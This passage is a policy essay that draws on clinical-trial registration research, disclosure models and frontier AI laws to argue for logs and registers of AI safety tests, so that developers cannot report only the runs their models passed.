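Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 from 2000 onward. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

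Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one, so they might have looked much like the earlier trials if their investigators had been free to choose which measure to emphasize. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether newer drugs had faced tougher comparisons, but about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

As Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, their study can't show that registration caused the drop. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop equally well. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute had also become much more involved in running its trials, and reporting standards had tightened.

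The funding dates in the paper's list of trials add to the doubt about whether registration caused the decline. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 2000, so their investigators couldn't have entered them in the public register at the start. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. Registering partway through could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes once they saw the results, but much of the decline came in trials designed before the register existed.

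The antidepressant comparison has a similar weakness. The newer trials were about three times as large as the older ones, and companies had meanwhile faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden antidepressant results. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part, but accept that reporting might have improved without them. A stronger test would compare trials that had to register with similar trials from the same years that didn't have to.

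### A register that nobody enforces

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and had submitted results at any time for 2,686 (63.8%). The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, and compliance hadn't improved since July 2018.

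*The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026) attributes unreported trial results to weak enforcement: the FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for failing to report, but agencies rarely impose penalties. Turner and colleagues put the fines that the government could have collected but didn't at more than $5 billion. In the deterrence condition for liability, the penalty *L* is large but the probability *p* of incurring it is close to zero, even though it is easy to see that results are missing.

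DeVito and colleagues could calculate these percentages only because the register lists trials whether or not they have results. This is an improvement over the journals of the 1990s, from which nobody outside the company and the FDA could tell what was missing. But someone still has to respond when results are missing. Laboratory receivers guessed too high when a sender showed nothing, which suggests that readers can't do this alone.

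The register isn't complete either. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Investigators had registered 64% of them in advance and had posted results in the register for 46%. They published the results of many of the remaining trials elsewhere.

DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for commercial sponsors as for universities and other non-industry sponsors. Sponsors with many trials also did better than those with few. Large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines. This is mildly encouraging for rules aimed at a few large AI developers, though regulators could fail to enforce those rules too.

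### How a register changes what people test

A register also affects which trials happen. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modeled drug companies that choose whether to run a trial and whether to publish the result. They found that a compulsory register of trials, combined with a voluntary database of results, is enough for full transparency. Once doctors can see that a trial took place, they can treat a missing result as bad news, so the company gains nothing by withholding it. A law requiring companies to post results should therefore be unnecessary if doctors are skeptical enough.

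The drawback is that companies run fewer trials, because a trial is worth less to a company that can't hide a failure. The developer in the easy-test example likewise stopped testing when the receiver could watch. The 2008 version of the paper goes further and concludes that a voluntary database without a compulsory register is better in principle. It gives registers qualified support only when doctors can't correctly anticipate whether a company would have run a trial. Readers of AI safety tests seem to be in that position, since few could guess even roughly how many runs there were.

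Some evidence suggests that disclosure rules can both encourage and discourage new clinical trials. Wang (2024) studied sponsors' decisions to start trials after disclosure requirements changed. Sponsors learned from the results that others had to disclose, and benefited most in medical areas where they had little expertise. But sponsors with more to lose from revealing their knowledge to competitors were less inclined to start new trials. This second effect depends on competition, not on doctors' skepticism, so it would apply even to a company with no unfavorable results to hide.

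Some manipulation happens before there is any result to register. Four years before their work on picking the highest scores, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) compared three ways to tilt a medical trial in *Persuasion Bias in Science: Can Economics Help?*

In their model, a treatment either works or doesn't at each of two sites, with even odds. The researcher treats one person and reports a score, which is 1 point if the person was healthy to begin with, plus 1 point if the treatment works at that site. The evaluator cares about the average effect across both sites. Suppose she approves only if she expects it to be at least 0.7, and that she gains the amount by which it exceeds 0.7. Only a score of 2 can persuade her:

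| What the researcher does | Chance of a score of 2 | Expected average effect after a 2 | Chance of approval | Evaluator's gain (honest trial = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an honest trial | 25% | 0.75 | 25% | 1 |
| Picks the site, knowing whether the treatment works at one of them | 38% | 0.67 | 0% | 0 |
| Picks the patient, knowing whether one of them is healthy | 38% | 0.75 | 38% | 1.5 |
| Runs a trial at each site and reports the better one | 44% | 0.71 | 44% | 0.5 |

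The evaluator expects the manipulation in each case and allows for it. Picking a healthy patient helps her, because a score of 2 still proves that the treatment works at that site, and an effective treatment is now more likely to produce that score. The ranking depends on how demanding she is, and an evaluator who would approve on weak evidence can gain from the other two kinds of manipulation.

A register of trials would expose a researcher who runs two trials and reports one, but not one who picks the site, because that researcher runs a single trial, registers it and reports it in full. Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that the researcher could learn which site to pick from an informal pilot. In this example, picking the site hurts both the researcher and the evaluator, because the evaluator never approves, and both would gain from a rule that took the choice away from the researcher.

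Such rules need safeguards because the people they bind may try to evade them. Medical trials assign patients to treatments at random to stop researchers from choosing healthy patients for the treatment being tested. Di Tillio and colleagues cite evidence that some researchers opened the sealed assignment envelopes early or held them up to the light. They also cite evidence that trials with poorly concealed assignments reported effects about 40% larger than trials with well-concealed ones.

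### What AI laws make visible

The main laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to show more, and some also let outsiders look at part of the pool:

| Rule | What the public sees | What an authority or auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments when a model comes out | Reports of critical incidents, and summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
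| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Independent audit every year, from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries, where the public needs them to judge or reduce serious risks | A detailed report on each of the riskiest models |

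None of these appears to require a developer to state how many tests it ran or to keep a log that includes abandoned runs. SB 53 requires developers to describe the role of outside evaluators in their assessments, but a developer that ran sixty tests could comply and still summarize only three that it passed.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, would have made developers record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. This would have made it easier to check the figures a developer reported. It would have done less to limit selective reporting, because it covered the tests used in an assessment but not those the developer had discarded.

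The EU code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for more detail than the state laws do, including how a model's scores compare across versions and test conditions, which would reveal some of the choices that a system card leaves out. It also calls for at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

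Random sampling is a simple remedy for selection. The developer that ran the easy test 60 times passed 24 times. If it chooses five runs to show, all five will be passes. If somebody else draws five at random from all 60, the chance that all five will be passes is less than 1%. However, the EU samples come from within a single evaluation, so they can't reveal an evaluation that the report never mentions.

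Illinois's audits could go further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as the first annual independent audits that any state requires of large frontier developers. How well they limit selective disclosure will depend on whether auditors examine test records or only confirm that a developer followed its own written framework. Auditors who only check compliance would have no reason to ask about reruns if the framework doesn't mention them.

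### A log of tests

A test log would record the date, model version, test, setup and score of each run as it happened. To help against selective reporting, it would have to include runs that the developer later considered faulty, and the software would have to write each entry before anyone saw the result. A public register could be much shorter. Before running its tests, a developer might list only those it plans to cite as evidence of safety, along with the score on each that would change its conclusion.

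The most serious objection to a public register is that engineers run a huge number of tests just to find out what is going on. Many of these tests have a bug in the setup or measure something that turns out not to matter. If developers had to register each one, they would explore less and discover fewer problems. A raw count of tests would also be misleading if many of them were run on closely related checkpoints.

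In medicine, researchers can explore first and then register the trial that is supposed to settle the question. A developer could likewise try whatever it liked and then register a final test with fresh questions. The fresh questions would guard against luck, because a setup that scored well by chance usually won't do so again. But the developer could still choose a test it expected the model to pass. If a model is safe on three tests and unsafe on seven, exploration would let the developer identify the three and register one of them. To prevent this, somebody else would have to choose the final test, or at least see the exploratory results.

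Some developers also have good reasons to keep details private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends openness by default but advises evaluators to withhold some material, including questions about building weapons, methods that broke a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in later models' training data. It suggests giving more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public, and giving the developer full findings on vulnerabilities.

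Publishing the number of tests helps attackers much less than publishing their contents. An attacker can use a prompt that defeated a safeguard, but readers who learn that 36 of 60 attempts succeeded mostly learn how strong the safeguard is. An attacker could still conclude from that figure that the model is worth attacking, so it might sometimes be better to give the figure to a regulator than to the public. But a developer that withholds it from everyone needs some reason other than the danger of publishing the details.

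The Canadian guidance calls for evaluators to describe their methods, the exact system they tested, any conflicts of interest and the statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't call for the number of tests they ran. Its example of uncertainty is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. This interval accounts for chance variation in one set of questions, but not for selecting the best result from several sets. A model with a true accuracy of 83% would score about 91% on the best of fifty such sets, with an interval from about 84% to 95%. The report would follow the advice on intervals, but its interval would exclude the true accuracy.

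The work of keeping records is a weaker objection to logs than to trial registers, because the software that runs a test can also record it. Reading the log takes more work than keeping it. Anthropic's first automated search of its own transcripts missed the January incident. A regulator that received hundreds of millions of entries might be no better off than one that received none, unless it could search them or drew a random sample.

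### Auditors who see what they are given

An auditor can examine failures that the developer would never publish and keep dangerous details private, but the auditor's own report also needs checking. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of what such a report should disclose: who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

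One study scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Each item earned 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The overall average was 0.86. Reports averaged 1.25 on what they had evaluated, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how the auditors were chosen and paid. All seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) scored zero on that last item.

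The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was, so an evaluator can get full marks for admitting that it had no outside review. Disclosing the auditor's access still matters a great deal, because a reader who doesn't know whether the auditor saw every run or only a folder the developer prepared can't tell how much of the pool the audit covers.

A developer could also select which audits to publish, so how it chooses its auditors matters. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of getting a favorable audit. If the developer quietly hires three auditors whose mistakes are independent and publishes only the best report, the chance that the published report is favorable rises to 66%. The developer could rule this out by announcing each audit before it begins, which would create a small register of audits.

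The six headings on an audit card do not include the number of tests the developer ran. An auditor could add that number, but would first have to know that the developer's log was complete. If the developer with sixty runs handed over a log of only its 24 passes, a random sample of any size would contain only passes. The auditor would have to compare the log with something the developer had less reason to edit, such as records of computer use or accounts from the engineers who ran the tests.

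The FDA avoids much of this difficulty because it receives the plan before the trial. An AI auditor usually arrives after the tests are over, when the developer already knows which results it would prefer not to disclose. The FDA is also in a weaker position after it approves a drug. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* describes how Merck delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. AI developers also keep changing and retesting their models after release, so an auditor who sees the complete log once a year would still lack the latest results for most of the year.
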